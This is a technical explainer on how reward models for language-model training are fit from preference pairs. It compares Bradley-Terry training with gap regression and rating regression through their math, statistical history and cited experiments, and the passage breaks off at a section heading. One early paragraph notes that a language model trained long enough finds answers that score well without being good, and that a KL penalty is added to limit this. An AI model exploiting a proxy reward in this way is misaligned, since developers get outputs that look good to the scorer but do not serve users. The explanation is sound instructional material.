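# Training reward models to predict quality gaps, compared with Bradley-Terry training

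## Reward models and the labels a pair of answers can carry

A reward model gives a numeric score to an answer to a given prompt. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning to train a language model to generate high-scoring answers more often. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The standard procedure, Bradley-Terry training, is named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons and fits the probability that one answer beats the other. A less common procedure, gap regression, trains the same kind of model to predict how much better one answer is on a numeric scale. The difference between two answers' scores measures the odds that one beats the other in Bradley-Terry training, and how much better one is in gap regression.

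### Why a model gives the scores

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. After this stage alone, it does little except continue the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

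Part of that further training is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers word by word. Imitation provides one acceptable answer per prompt, but does not show which of two acceptable answers is better or what to avoid. Reinforcement learning can use that information, but it needs a score for each whole answer. A program can score answers to some tasks by checking the result of a calculation or running tests on code, but no program can check whether advice is tactful or an explanation is clear. People who could not write down a rule for these qualities can still compare two answers, and Lambert traces the method to such problems, where the goal is hard to specify. People cannot read every answer that a training run generates, so a model learns to predict their judgements and scores the answers in their place.

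The procedure has three steps and starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Lambert counts training that model as a separate step.

1. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, compare pairs of answers and label them.
2. Developers train the reward model on the labelled pairs.
3. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well and lowers that of the others.

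A known risk of the third step is that the language model, if trained for long enough, will find answers that score well without being good, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the language model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model. The strength of the reward relative to this penalty depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, which is one reason it matters what the scores measure.

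### From text to a number

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a left-to-right language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from that token and all the tokens before it. The final layer normally converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. In the implementation Lambert describes, a linear layer with a single output replaces that final layer. The developer feeds in the prompt followed by one answer, and the new layer converts the hidden state at the last real (non-padding) token, which depends on the whole text, into one number. This number is the score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y.

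For a preference pair the model runs twice with the same weights, once per answer. With A and B as the two answers, the predicted difference is

Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

In both Bradley-Terry training and gap regression, the loss, which training reduces, depends only on Δ. The loss is one line of code, so a developer can switch between the two methods by changing that line and supplying a different label. Lambert adds that developers usually make only one pass through the data because reward models overfit easily.

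A second architecture, the joint comparator, takes both answers in one input and outputs a comparison without scoring either alone. It can use details that matter only when the answers are compared, but turning its comparison into a reward for a single answer takes an extra step.

### Four labels for one pair

One of Lambert's examples of style has two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A is warm. It acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one practice run and choosing one or two main points, and recommends rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The label values below are invented for illustration.

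The simplest label is the annotator's choice between the two answers. If the annotator picks A, the dataset records only that A beat B, whether the preference was narrow or overwhelming.

With a graded label, the annotator also marks how strong the preference is, for example from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (no difference) to +3 (A is much better). If the annotator marks +2, the quality gap for the pair, written g, is +2. The units of g are specific to this scale, and the step from 1 to 2 may or may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

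Annotators can also rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. If A gets 4 and B gets 3, subtracting gives g = +1. The same person could mark this pair +2 on the comparison scale without contradiction, because the two scales have different units. Separate ratings also preserve the level of quality, which comparisons discard. A pair rated 4 and 3 has the same gap as a pair rated 2 and 1, but both answers in the second pair are worse.

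The last kind of label needs several annotators. If ten people each choose A or B and seven pick A, the label is the share who picked A, 0.7. Such a probability is called a soft label when it is used as a training target in place of a win or a loss. The share measures how much annotators agree, not how much better A is. If A and B were identical except for one spelling mistake in B, nearly everybody might pick A, and the share would be close to 1 for a trivial difference. Conversely, a warm answer and a blunt one could split annotators evenly even though each of them felt strongly.

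*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reprints data from a 1950s experiment that recorded both the direction and the strength of each preference. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-step scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Seventeen preferred ribbon 1 to ribbon 2, eight preferred ribbon 2, and five had no preference. For ribbons 3 and 5 the count was closer, at 16 to 10 with four undecided. Yet if the seven steps are scored from −3 to +3, the average preference is about 0.43 of a step for both pairs. The averages can match even though the counts differ because the average weights each secretary's preference by its strength.

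### What the three training methods fit

Bradley-Terry training fits scores so that their difference, passed through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), matches the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ).

It does this by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The difference between two answers' scores is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer is preferred. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even chance, a difference of 1 to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. The share of 0.7 from the presentation example corresponds to a difference of about 0.85.

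Gap regression fits the predicted difference to the numeric gap label, usually by minimising the squared error

(Δ − g)².

The label can be a direct grade or the difference between two ratings. If the grade is +2, training pulls the difference between the two scores towards 2. That difference means two steps on the annotators' scale and doesn't imply any particular probability that the next annotator would agree.

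Rating regression fits each answer's score to its own rating s, one answer at a time, by minimising

(r(x, y) − s)².

In the example, rating regression pulls the score of A towards 4 and the score of B towards 3. If it succeeds perfectly, the scores also differ by the right amount, as gap regression requires. An imperfect model, however, can have different errors under the two methods. If it scores A and B at 3 and 2 when the ratings are 4 and 3, its error is zero under gap regression but 1 on each answer under rating regression. A model trained with rating regression has to learn which prompts tend to attract low ratings and which annotators tend to give high ones, as well as which answer is better. People use the word "regression" for both methods, but most published comparisons with Bradley-Terry training test rating regression.

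### Only differences are fixed

Adding 100 to every score leaves each Δ unchanged. Lambert makes this point about the Bradley-Terry formula, and it also holds for gap regression, because both losses contain the scores only as a difference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 3.1 for a single answer has no meaning until it is compared with another score.

In language-model data, the labels leave more than one constant undetermined. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so the labels would fit equally well if a different constant were added to the scores for each prompt. Statisticians had already met this problem in the design of experiments. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, requires a "connected" design, one in which the items do not fall into two groups with no comparison between them. A dataset of preference pairs over thousands of prompts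 falls into thousands of such groups, because nobody compares an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. A reward model still scores answers to different prompts, because one network with shared weights handles all of them, but the labels do not determine how those scores should compare. Rating regression does determine this, to the extent that annotators use the rating scale the same way across prompts.

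### Where the methods come from

Both pairwise methods grew out of statistics for judgements that lack a natural unit of measurement, taste above all. Bradley and Terry (1952) gave each item a positive strength and set the probability that item i wins against item j at

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength, and the probability that one item is preferred to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Multiplying all strengths by the same factor changes no probability, so Bradley and Terry required the strengths to sum to 1, as Bradley recounts in the 1982 survey. Writing each strength as e to the power of a score turns the ratio into the sigmoid of a score difference, the form that reward models use. In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two judges compared pairs of pork roasts from pigs on three different diets. Bradley credits the formula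 first to Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have proposed it in 1929 for rating chess players.

Henry Scheffé published a method for graded paired comparisons in the same year as Bradley and Terry. According to Agresti, Scheffé assigned numeric scores to the steps of the response scale and fitted them by ordinary least squares, so that the expected score for a pair equals the difference between two item parameters. This is gap regression with one free parameter per item instead of a neural network. *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique* (Jameel, 2025) applies the same design to six kinds of potato chips, with responses scored from −3 to +3 and half of the judges getting each pair in the reverse order. The method needs the reversal because it also estimates the effect of presentation order.

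Bradley (1953) already weighed the two approaches in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*. He conceded that ranks hide the size of differences where people can judge size, but warned that when differences are small and hard to detect, a scoring scale may suggest a precision that the judgements lack. He still thought Scheffé's method very well suited to consumer studies in which some time passes between the two samples. Agresti later connected the two approaches by treating the grades as ordered categories instead of numbers. The logistic form of his models reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when the scale has only two categories, "better" and "worse".

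Squared loss on score differences entered machine learning through research on ranking. In *Magnitude-Preserving Ranking Algorithms*, Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi (2007) had in mind search engines and film recommendations, where a system might cut off a list of results at the point where predicted quality drops sharply, which it can't find from the order alone. Their loss is the squared difference between the predicted score gap and the true rating gap for two items. The true gaps were calculated by subtracting ratings, so no annotator graded a pair directly. Gap regression differs from rating regression in that an error common to every item adds nothing to the loss, because, by the report's algebra, the squared gap loss over all pairs of items equals twice the variance of the rating errors.

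They tested the algorithm on film ratings from 1 to 5 and compared it with RankBoost, an algorithm that learns from order alone. The mean squared difference was about 2 for their algorithm in each of three groups of reviewers and between 12.9 and 21.4 for RankBoost. However, RankBoost's training does not tie its scores to the rating scale, so a measure based on magnitudes favours the new algorithm.

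## What each loss estimates

Suppose many annotators label the same two answers, A and B, and the model can set the predicted difference Δ to any value. Training moves Δ towards the value with the lowest average loss, and this value is what the method estimates. For Bradley-Terry training, it is the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. For gap regression, it is the average of the annotators' gap labels.

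### Bradley-Terry from hidden scores and noise

The sigmoid formula follows from a simple account of how people choose, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out for language-model data. Each answer has a fixed true score, r_A or r_B. Each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias, b_A or b_B, and picks the answer whose score plus bias is higher. The annotator therefore picks A when

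r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B, or equivalently b_B − b_A < r_A − r_B.

The probability that A wins is thus the probability that the difference between the two biases falls below the true gap. Sun and colleagues assume that this difference follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. A logistic variable falls below t with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so

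P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumption holds, for example, when the two biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the same scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by treating each answer's score as a random quantity and computing the probability that one exceeds the other.

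With normally distributed noise, the same argument gives Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the gap is 1.28 under Thurstone's model and 2.20 under Bradley-Terry. The two models' gaps differ by a nearly constant factor when opinion is divided, but the factor grows as opinion becomes one-sided. At 99%, the gaps are 2.33 and 4.60.

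Score differences also depend on the size of the noise. If the noise has scale c, the formula becomes σ((r_A − r_B)/c), so the choices determine only the true gap divided by c. A true gap of 2 produces 88% agreement when c is 1 and 62% when c is 4, so Bradley-Terry training would give score differences of 2 and 0.5. Sun and colleagues note that the constant can be absorbed into the scores, which is harmless if c is the same everywhere. But if annotators judge arithmetic more consistently than poetry, equal quality gaps on the two kinds of prompt will get unequal score differences.

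The loss comes from maximum likelihood. For one label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice, which is −log σ(Δ) if A won and −log(1 − σ(Δ)) if B won. If a share p of annotators prefer A, the average loss is

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

Its slope with respect to Δ simplifies to σ(Δ) − p. The slope is zero where σ(Δ) = p, which means

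Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

The slope increases with Δ, so this is the only minimum. This last step does not depend on hidden scores or logistic noise. If 90% of annotators choose A for any reason, the minimiser is log 9, or 2.20. The account of hidden scores is needed only to interpret 2.20 as an amount of quality instead of a degree of agreement.

### Gap regression and the average label

For gap regression, let ḡ be the average gap label for the pair. The average squared error splits into two parts:

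average of (Δ − g)² = (Δ − ḡ)² + variance of g.

The variance does not depend on Δ, so the loss is lowest at Δ = ḡ. This needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, but averaging the labels has to make sense, because a label of +3 counts as exactly three times a label of +1.

Gap regression can also be trained on plain win/loss labels, with +1 when A wins and −1 when B wins. If p is the share of votes for A, the average label is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is A's vote margin over B.

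| Share preferring A | Bradley-Terry difference | Gap regression on ±1 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 |

Both columns rise with p, so with win/loss labels the two methods rank pairs in the same order and differ only in how far apart they place them. The vote margin can't exceed 1, while the log-odds grow without limit as annotators approach full agreement. Training with squared error on these labels does not recover how strongly each annotator preferred a response, because the annotators never recorded it.

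That growth makes the log-odds hard to estimate when nearly all annotators agree. If 99% of all possible annotators would prefer A, there is about a 37% chance that everyone in a sample of 100 will prefer A. The estimated log-odds would then be infinite, while the estimated vote margin would be 1 instead of the true 0.98, a negligible error.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, place both losses in one family. A practitioner first specifies how labels would be distributed if two items were equally good. Call this distribution f(g). When the items differ by θ, the model multiplies f(g) by e^(gθ) and rescales, which shifts probability towards labels that favour the better item. The loss for one label is then

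Φ(θ) − gθ,

where Φ(θ) is the logarithm of the average of e^(gθ) under f. Averaged over annotators, the slope of this loss is Φ′(θ) − ḡ. Every method in the family therefore uses a pair's labels only through their average, and the methods differ in the function that converts the average into a score difference.

If equally good items would get +1 and −1 half the time each, the model is Bradley-Terry, and θ is half the log-odds because the two labels are 2 apart. (The paper's formula equating the two models omits this factor of two.) If labels for equally good items would follow a normal distribution with variance 1, then Φ(θ) = θ²/2, and the loss is half the squared error plus a term that doesn't depend on θ. Gap regression is therefore the maximum-likelihood method for normally distributed labels, but it still estimates the average label when the labels aren't normal.

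The family also has members for graded labels on a bounded scale. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare pairs of videos with a slider, uses a version in which equally good videos would get labels spread evenly from −1 to +1. An average label of 0.8 then means a θ of about 5, compared with 1.10 for plain wins and losses and 0.8 for squared error. In a simulation with 500 items and data generated from this version, Fageot and colleagues recovered the scores more accurately when the response scale had more steps.

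Tournesol's developers first used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. *Tournesol* (2021) explains that a label of exactly 0 has the same effect under that loss as no label. In their formula, the loss for a label of 0 is constant, so it does not move the scores. Under gap regression, a label of 0 is evidence that the two items are equally good, so training pulls Δ towards 0.

### Two pairs in opposite order

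With graded labels, the two methods can differ on which of two pairs has the larger gap. In an invented example, ten annotators grade each pair from −3 to +3.

On pair 1, nine annotators rate A slightly better (+1) and one rates B slightly better (−1). On pair 2, seven rate A far better (+3) and three rate B slightly better (−1).

Bradley-Terry training uses only the directions. The share for A is 0.9 on pair 1 and 0.7 on pair 2, so the fitted differences are

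log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

Gap regression averages the grades:

(9 × 1 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and (7 × 3 − 3 × 1)/10 = 1.8.

Bradley-Terry training gives pair 1 the larger difference, while gap regression gives pair 2 the larger one. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. The Bradley-Terry difference measures agreement among annotators, and a value of 2.20 corresponds to odds of nine to one. Gap regression measures strength of preference, and its value of 1.8 is the mean grade, although no annotator gave that grade.

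Both methods put A ahead in these pairs, but they can disagree about which answer is better in others. If six annotators slightly prefer A (+1) and four strongly prefer B (−3), the Bradley-Terry difference is +0.41, which favours A, but the average grade is −0.6, which favours B.

The gap-regression results also depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. If "much better" counts as x instead of 3, pair 2 averages (7x − 3)/10, which exceeds pair 1's 0.8 only if x is above about 1.57. Bradley-Terry training gives 2.20 for pair 1 and 0.85 for pair 2 for any x above 0. If a developer gives the top grade a value below about 1.57, both methods therefore order the pairs the same way.

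Real preference datasets rarely have ten labels for a pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with chatbot leaderboards, where people vote between competing models' answers. On one leaderboard, 1.7 million comparisons covered only 130 models, so each model had a usable record of wins and losses. In reward-model data, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so N answers give only N/2 labels. The network has to pool evidence across pairs it represents similarly. The Bradley-Terry target is then the log-odds within such a group of pairs, and the gap-regression target is the group's average grade.

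Statisticians have fitted Bradley-Terry scores from item features since the 1970s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in the same terms, as logistic regression on reward differences. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward function is sufficiently smooth, the preference probabilities predicted by a well-trained network converge to the true ones as the data grow. Their error measure caps the penalty for any one pair, because it could otherwise become infinite as a predicted probability approaches 0. The guarantee is therefore weakest for very one-sided pairs, where the score differences are largest.

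### How each loss moves the gap

Each training step moves Δ opposite to the gradient of the loss, and a larger gradient pushes it harder. A negative gradient therefore shifts Δ in A's favour. For a pair that A won, the Bradley-Terry gradient is σ(Δ) − 1. The gradient of half the squared error, which has the same minimiser as the squared error, is Δ − g.

| Current Δ | Bradley-Terry, A preferred | Half-squared error, g = +1 |
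|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.982 | −5 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.269 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.018 | +3 |

The Bradley-Terry gradient is negative in every row, so another win for A always pushes the scores further apart, though the push weakens as A's lead grows. Squared error moves the predicted gap toward the label. At Δ = 4 with a label of +1, the predicted gap is three steps too wide, so training narrows it.

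In Bradley-Terry training, only a vote for the other answer can narrow a gap. On pair 1 from the example, when Δ reaches 2.20, each of the nine votes for A contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.1 that widens the gap, and the one vote for B contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.9 that narrows it, so the gradients cancel. If all ten annotators had chosen A, the loss would keep falling towards zero as Δ grew, and no finite Δ would minimise it.

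Every pair with a single label is unanimous in this sense. In practice, the shared weights limit the gaps, because widening one gap changes the scores on other pairs, some of which have the opposite label. Developers also stop training early. For one isolated pair with very small training steps, Δ eventually grows logarithmically with training time, so the size of a very large Bradley-Terry difference partly reflects when training stopped. Fageot and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution, but the penalty's strength then affects the size of the gaps.

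The bounded Bradley-Terry gradient is an advantage when labels are wrong. If Δ is 4 and an annotator chooses B by mistake, the Bradley-Terry gradient is 0.982, and it cannot exceed 1. If the mistaken label is −3, the half-squared error has a gradient of 7. Fageot and colleagues prove a related result for their family, with a penalty on large scores. When the labels are bounded, adding or changing one comparison can shift the fitted scores by only a limited amount. The version with normally distributed labels has no such limit, since a single label could be arbitrarily large. Annotation scales stop at about 3, which reduces the problem for gap regression but does not eliminate it.

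### Distance between the two answers

The gradient so far describes how Δ should change, but training changes the model's weights. The chain rule gives the gradient for the weights as

(σ(Δ) − 1) × ∇(r_A − r_B)

for a pair that A won, where the second factor describes how sensitive the score difference is to each weight. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that this factor makes some pairs count much more than others, even when the model is equally wrong about them.

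The last layer computes the score linearly from the hidden state h, so the gradient for its weights has a length of exactly

|σ(Δ) − 1| × ‖h_A − h_B‖,

where the second term is the distance between the hidden states of the two answers. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound proportional to this distance, under a smoothness assumption. Their measurements support the connection. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the full gradient grew with the distance.

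In one example pair, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. The texts have little in common, so their hidden states are far apart and the update is large. In another pair, two programs are almost identical, but one contains a logical error that makes it useless. Their hidden states are close together, so the model learns little from the pair even if it has ranked the programs wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

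Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ/(‖h_A − h_B‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Close pairs get more weight and distant pairs get less. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the distance itself.

Xie and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on each of two datasets with 80,000 pairs. NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy in all four settings, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Reasoning accuracy rose more, by 3.3 to 7.6 points, but some other categories got worse. For example, Llama's chat accuracy on the Skywork dataset fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. Without the running average, Gemma's average accuracy on the other dataset dropped to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of ordinary Bradley-Terry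 training.

Squared error has the same second factor, so this finding is not an argument for gap regression. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is (Δ − g) × ∇(r_A − r_B), so close pairs produce small updates there too. The same reweighting could be applied to gap regression, although Xie and colleagues did not propose that. Reweighting changes which pairs the network fits best when it cannot fit them all, but it does not change what either loss estimates for a single pair, because multiplying a loss by a positive number leaves its minimum in place.

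### Rating regression adds a shared offset

Rating regression has no term for the difference between answers, but its loss contains one. Let e_A and e_B be the errors on the two ratings, so that e_A = r_A − s_A and e_B = r_B − s_B. Their difference, e_A − e_B, equals Δ − g, the error in the gap. Let m be their average, which is the offset that the two scores share. Then

e_A² + e_B² = ½(Δ − g)² + 2m².

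For one pair, the rating loss is half the gap-regression loss plus twice the squared offset.

A model that cannot make both parts small may be less accurate on the gap. In the earlier example, A and B were rated 4 and 3, and a model scored them 3 and 2. A second model might instead score them 3.4 and 3.6.

| Scores for A and B | Gap part, ½(Δ − g)² | Offset part, 2m² | Rating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
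| 3 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.4 and 3.6 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

The second model has the lower loss under rating regression, even though it ranks the answers wrongly, while the first has the lower loss under gap regression because it predicts the gap exactly. Learning the offset is useful only if scores must be comparable across prompts.

A sufficiently accurate rating model will still get the gaps right because, by the decomposition, the squared gap error is at most twice the rating loss. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a low squared error on ratings also limits the error in predicted preference probabilities. The proof assumes that the sigmoid of the true rating difference is the true preference probability, so a gap of one rating point would have to mean 73% agreement. In the ten-annotator example, pair 2's average gap of 1.8 would imply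 86% agreement, but actual agreement was 70%.

Ratings are also noisy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that some evaluators give inflated ratings and others conservative ones, and that these habits can change over time. If the same person rates both answers, a constant bias cancels in the gap but remains in the offset. If different people rate them, their biases affect both the gap and the offset.

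### When no set of scores fits

The derivation of the minimisers above allowed Δ to take any value for each pair. But a reward model gives each answer one score, so the difference in score between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

Bradley-Terry training requires log-odds to add. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, so 98.8% should prefer A to C. If only 90% do, no scores can reproduce all three figures. Gap regression requires the average labels to add. With plain ±1 labels, the first two averages are 0.8, so the third would have to be 1.6, but an average of these labels cannot exceed 1. Squared error on plain labels therefore fails to fit even data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Graded labels might add up better if annotators grade two equal, slight improvements combined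 twice as high as either one alone.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data without assuming that true scores exist. They ask when some set of scores could reproduce the preference probabilities. The exact condition concerns how often the dataset has A as the winner and B as the loser, relative to the reverse. Scores exist if and only if this ratio can be written as

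h(x, A)/h(x, B)

for some positive function h that depends on one answer at a time. The score is then the logarithm of h.

One way of building a dataset guarantees this. If the winning answer and the losing answer are independent draws for each prompt, from a distribution of winners p₊ and a distribution of losers p₋, the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The score is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)), up to a constant for each prompt.

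When a developer takes the winners from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one, the reward model's score measures how much more likely the strong model is to write the answer than the weak model is. Suppose the strong model opens 10% of its answers with a certain phrase, the weak model opens 1% with it, and the phrase is unrelated to everything else in the answer. The phrase then adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score, whether or not it improves the answer.

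Other datasets break the independence. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a winner made by editing the loser. They treat this as a warning sign rather than proof of failure, because preferences can fit the Bradley-Terry model without independence. Independence is also hard to test in data as complex as text.

When no scores fit, Bradley-Terry training still gives a definite answer. Pukdee and colleagues show that its loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average, over the compared pairs, of

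KL(true preference probability ‖ σ(Δ)).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and here each distribution has only two outcomes. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, which is called a KL projection. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, so the model loses the circular preference. When no exact fit exists, the choice of which answers to compare affects the scores, because pairs that appear more often count for more in the average.

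Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data by distorting a set of Bradley-Terry preferences in a way that left the closest Bradley-Terry fit unchanged. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the expected ones for both the original and the distorted preferences. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the distorted ones. More data moves the scores toward the closest fit but cannot remove the difference between that fit and the preferences.

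Gap regression also makes a projection when no set of scores can reproduce all the average gaps. It finds the scores whose differences have the smallest average squared distance from those gaps, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

### How much data the scores need

Even when suitable scores exist, a finite dataset may not be enough to find them. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how much data Bradley-Terry training needs. One is a pair's margin, which is the size of its true score difference. The model still ranks the two answers correctly if the error in the learned difference is smaller than the margin, so pairs with larger margins tolerate more error.

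Connectivity, written λ, describes how well the compared pairs cover the comparisons on which the model will be tested. For two scoring functions, the calculation divides how much their score differences disagree on the compared pairs by how much the functions disagree on test answers, ignoring any constant shift for a prompt. λ is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions that the model could represent. If two functions agree on every training comparison but disagree on the test answers, λ is zero and the data cannot show which is right. For a fixed list of items with one free score each, requiring a positive λ is the same as requiring the connected design that Bradley described.

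The two properties appear together in a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k, the bound is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a term proportional to

C/(k²λ),

where C depends on the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the dataset grows. Low connectivity therefore increases the amount of data needed, and small margins increase it further.

Large score differences are harder to estimate with the Bradley-Terry loss, and this affects the constants in the proof. The loss's curvature, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), determines how clearly it distinguishes between nearby values of the score difference Δ. The curvature is 0.25 at Δ = 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. A vote between two very unequal answers almost always goes the same way, so it provides little information about whether the difference is 4 or 5. Half the squared error has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so a grade is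 equally informative at every gap, provided that annotators grade large gaps as consistently as small ones.

In an experiment on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained a separate scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of four public preference datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each. They tested all four models on pairs that another reward model had relabelled, taken from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

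| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins and the highest connectivity, and the model trained on it beat the models trained on the two safety-oriented datasets. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best. UltraFeedback had large margins and fairly high connectivity, but it also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test pairs. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF, although PKU-SafeRLHF had a slightly smaller margin and roughly a quarter of the connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin, connectivity and data source.

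Connectivity depends only on score differences and the choice of pairs, with no sigmoid, so the step in the proof that carries errors from the training pairs to the test pairs also works for gap regression. Graded labels can reduce the number of annotations needed to measure each gap, but they can't make up for comparisons missing from the dataset.

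## What each method assumes about the labels, and what annotators supply

Bradley-Terry training fits the log-odds of a preference, and gap regression fits the average grade, whatever the labels mean. To interpret either quantity as an amount of quality, a developer has to make assumptions about the annotators, and those assumptions differ between the two methods.

| | Bradley-Terry training | Gap regression |
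|---|---|---|
| Source of the gap's size | How often annotators disagree | The grades they give |
| Annotators | Share one set of scores and differ only by noise | Share one set of scores and use the scale alike |
| Errors | Equally large on every pair | Average to zero on every pair |
| Scale | None needed | Every step stands for the same amount of quality |
| Three or more answers | Log-odds add up | Gaps add up |

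The last row rules out circular preferences under both methods.

Bradley-Terry training treats disagreement among annotators as a sign that two answers are close in quality. This inference fails when all annotators notice the same trivial flaw, because they agree even though the answers are close. It also fails when noise differs between prompts, because votes measure a gap only relative to the noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) models a separate noise level for each prompt, but a wide gap on a vague prompt and a narrow gap on a clear one can still produce the same split of votes.

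Gap regression needs no such inference, but it assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" represents the same difference in quality as the step from "better" to "much better". It also assumes that annotators' errors cancel out, which is harder near the ends of the scale. Suppose the right grade for a pair is +3 and one annotator in five is off by a step, half of them upwards. Those who err downwards give +2, but those who err upwards still give +3 because there is no +4, so the average grade is 2.9.

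### The ceiling on a graded scale

Suppose an annotator grades A much better than B (+3) and B much better than C (+3). If gaps add up, A should beat C by +6, but the scale stops at +3. The annotator has made no mistake, yet no set of scores can match all three labels. Gap regression on the three pairs minimises

(Δ_AB − 3)² + (Δ_BC − 3)² + (Δ_AB + Δ_BC − 3)².

The minimum is at Δ_AB = Δ_BC = 2, which puts A ahead of C by 4. Every fitted gap is one step away from its label. The distortion grows with the number of answers. If n answers form a chain in which each is much better than the next, and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted gap between neighbours is 6/n. With six answers, this gap is 1, the label for "slightly better".

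Log-odds have no such ceiling. If 95.3% of annotators prefer A to B and 95.3% prefer B to C, each difference in log-odds is about 3. The two add up to 6, which corresponds to a possible share of 99.8%, although votes are a poor measure of differences that large.

In most preference datasets, the conflict between capped labels and additive gaps isn't visible. If annotators label A over B and B over C as +3 each but never compare A with C, gap regression fits both labels exactly and predicts a gap of 6 for the missing pair. When each prompt has only two answers, the cap still affects the model's scores through the network's shared weights. A pair that differs by one large improvement and a pair that differs by two both get a label of +3, so the model learns to undervalue the second improvement. Agresti's models for ordered categories avoid this because their top category can cover every gap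 above some threshold.

### Seven options and three to five annotators

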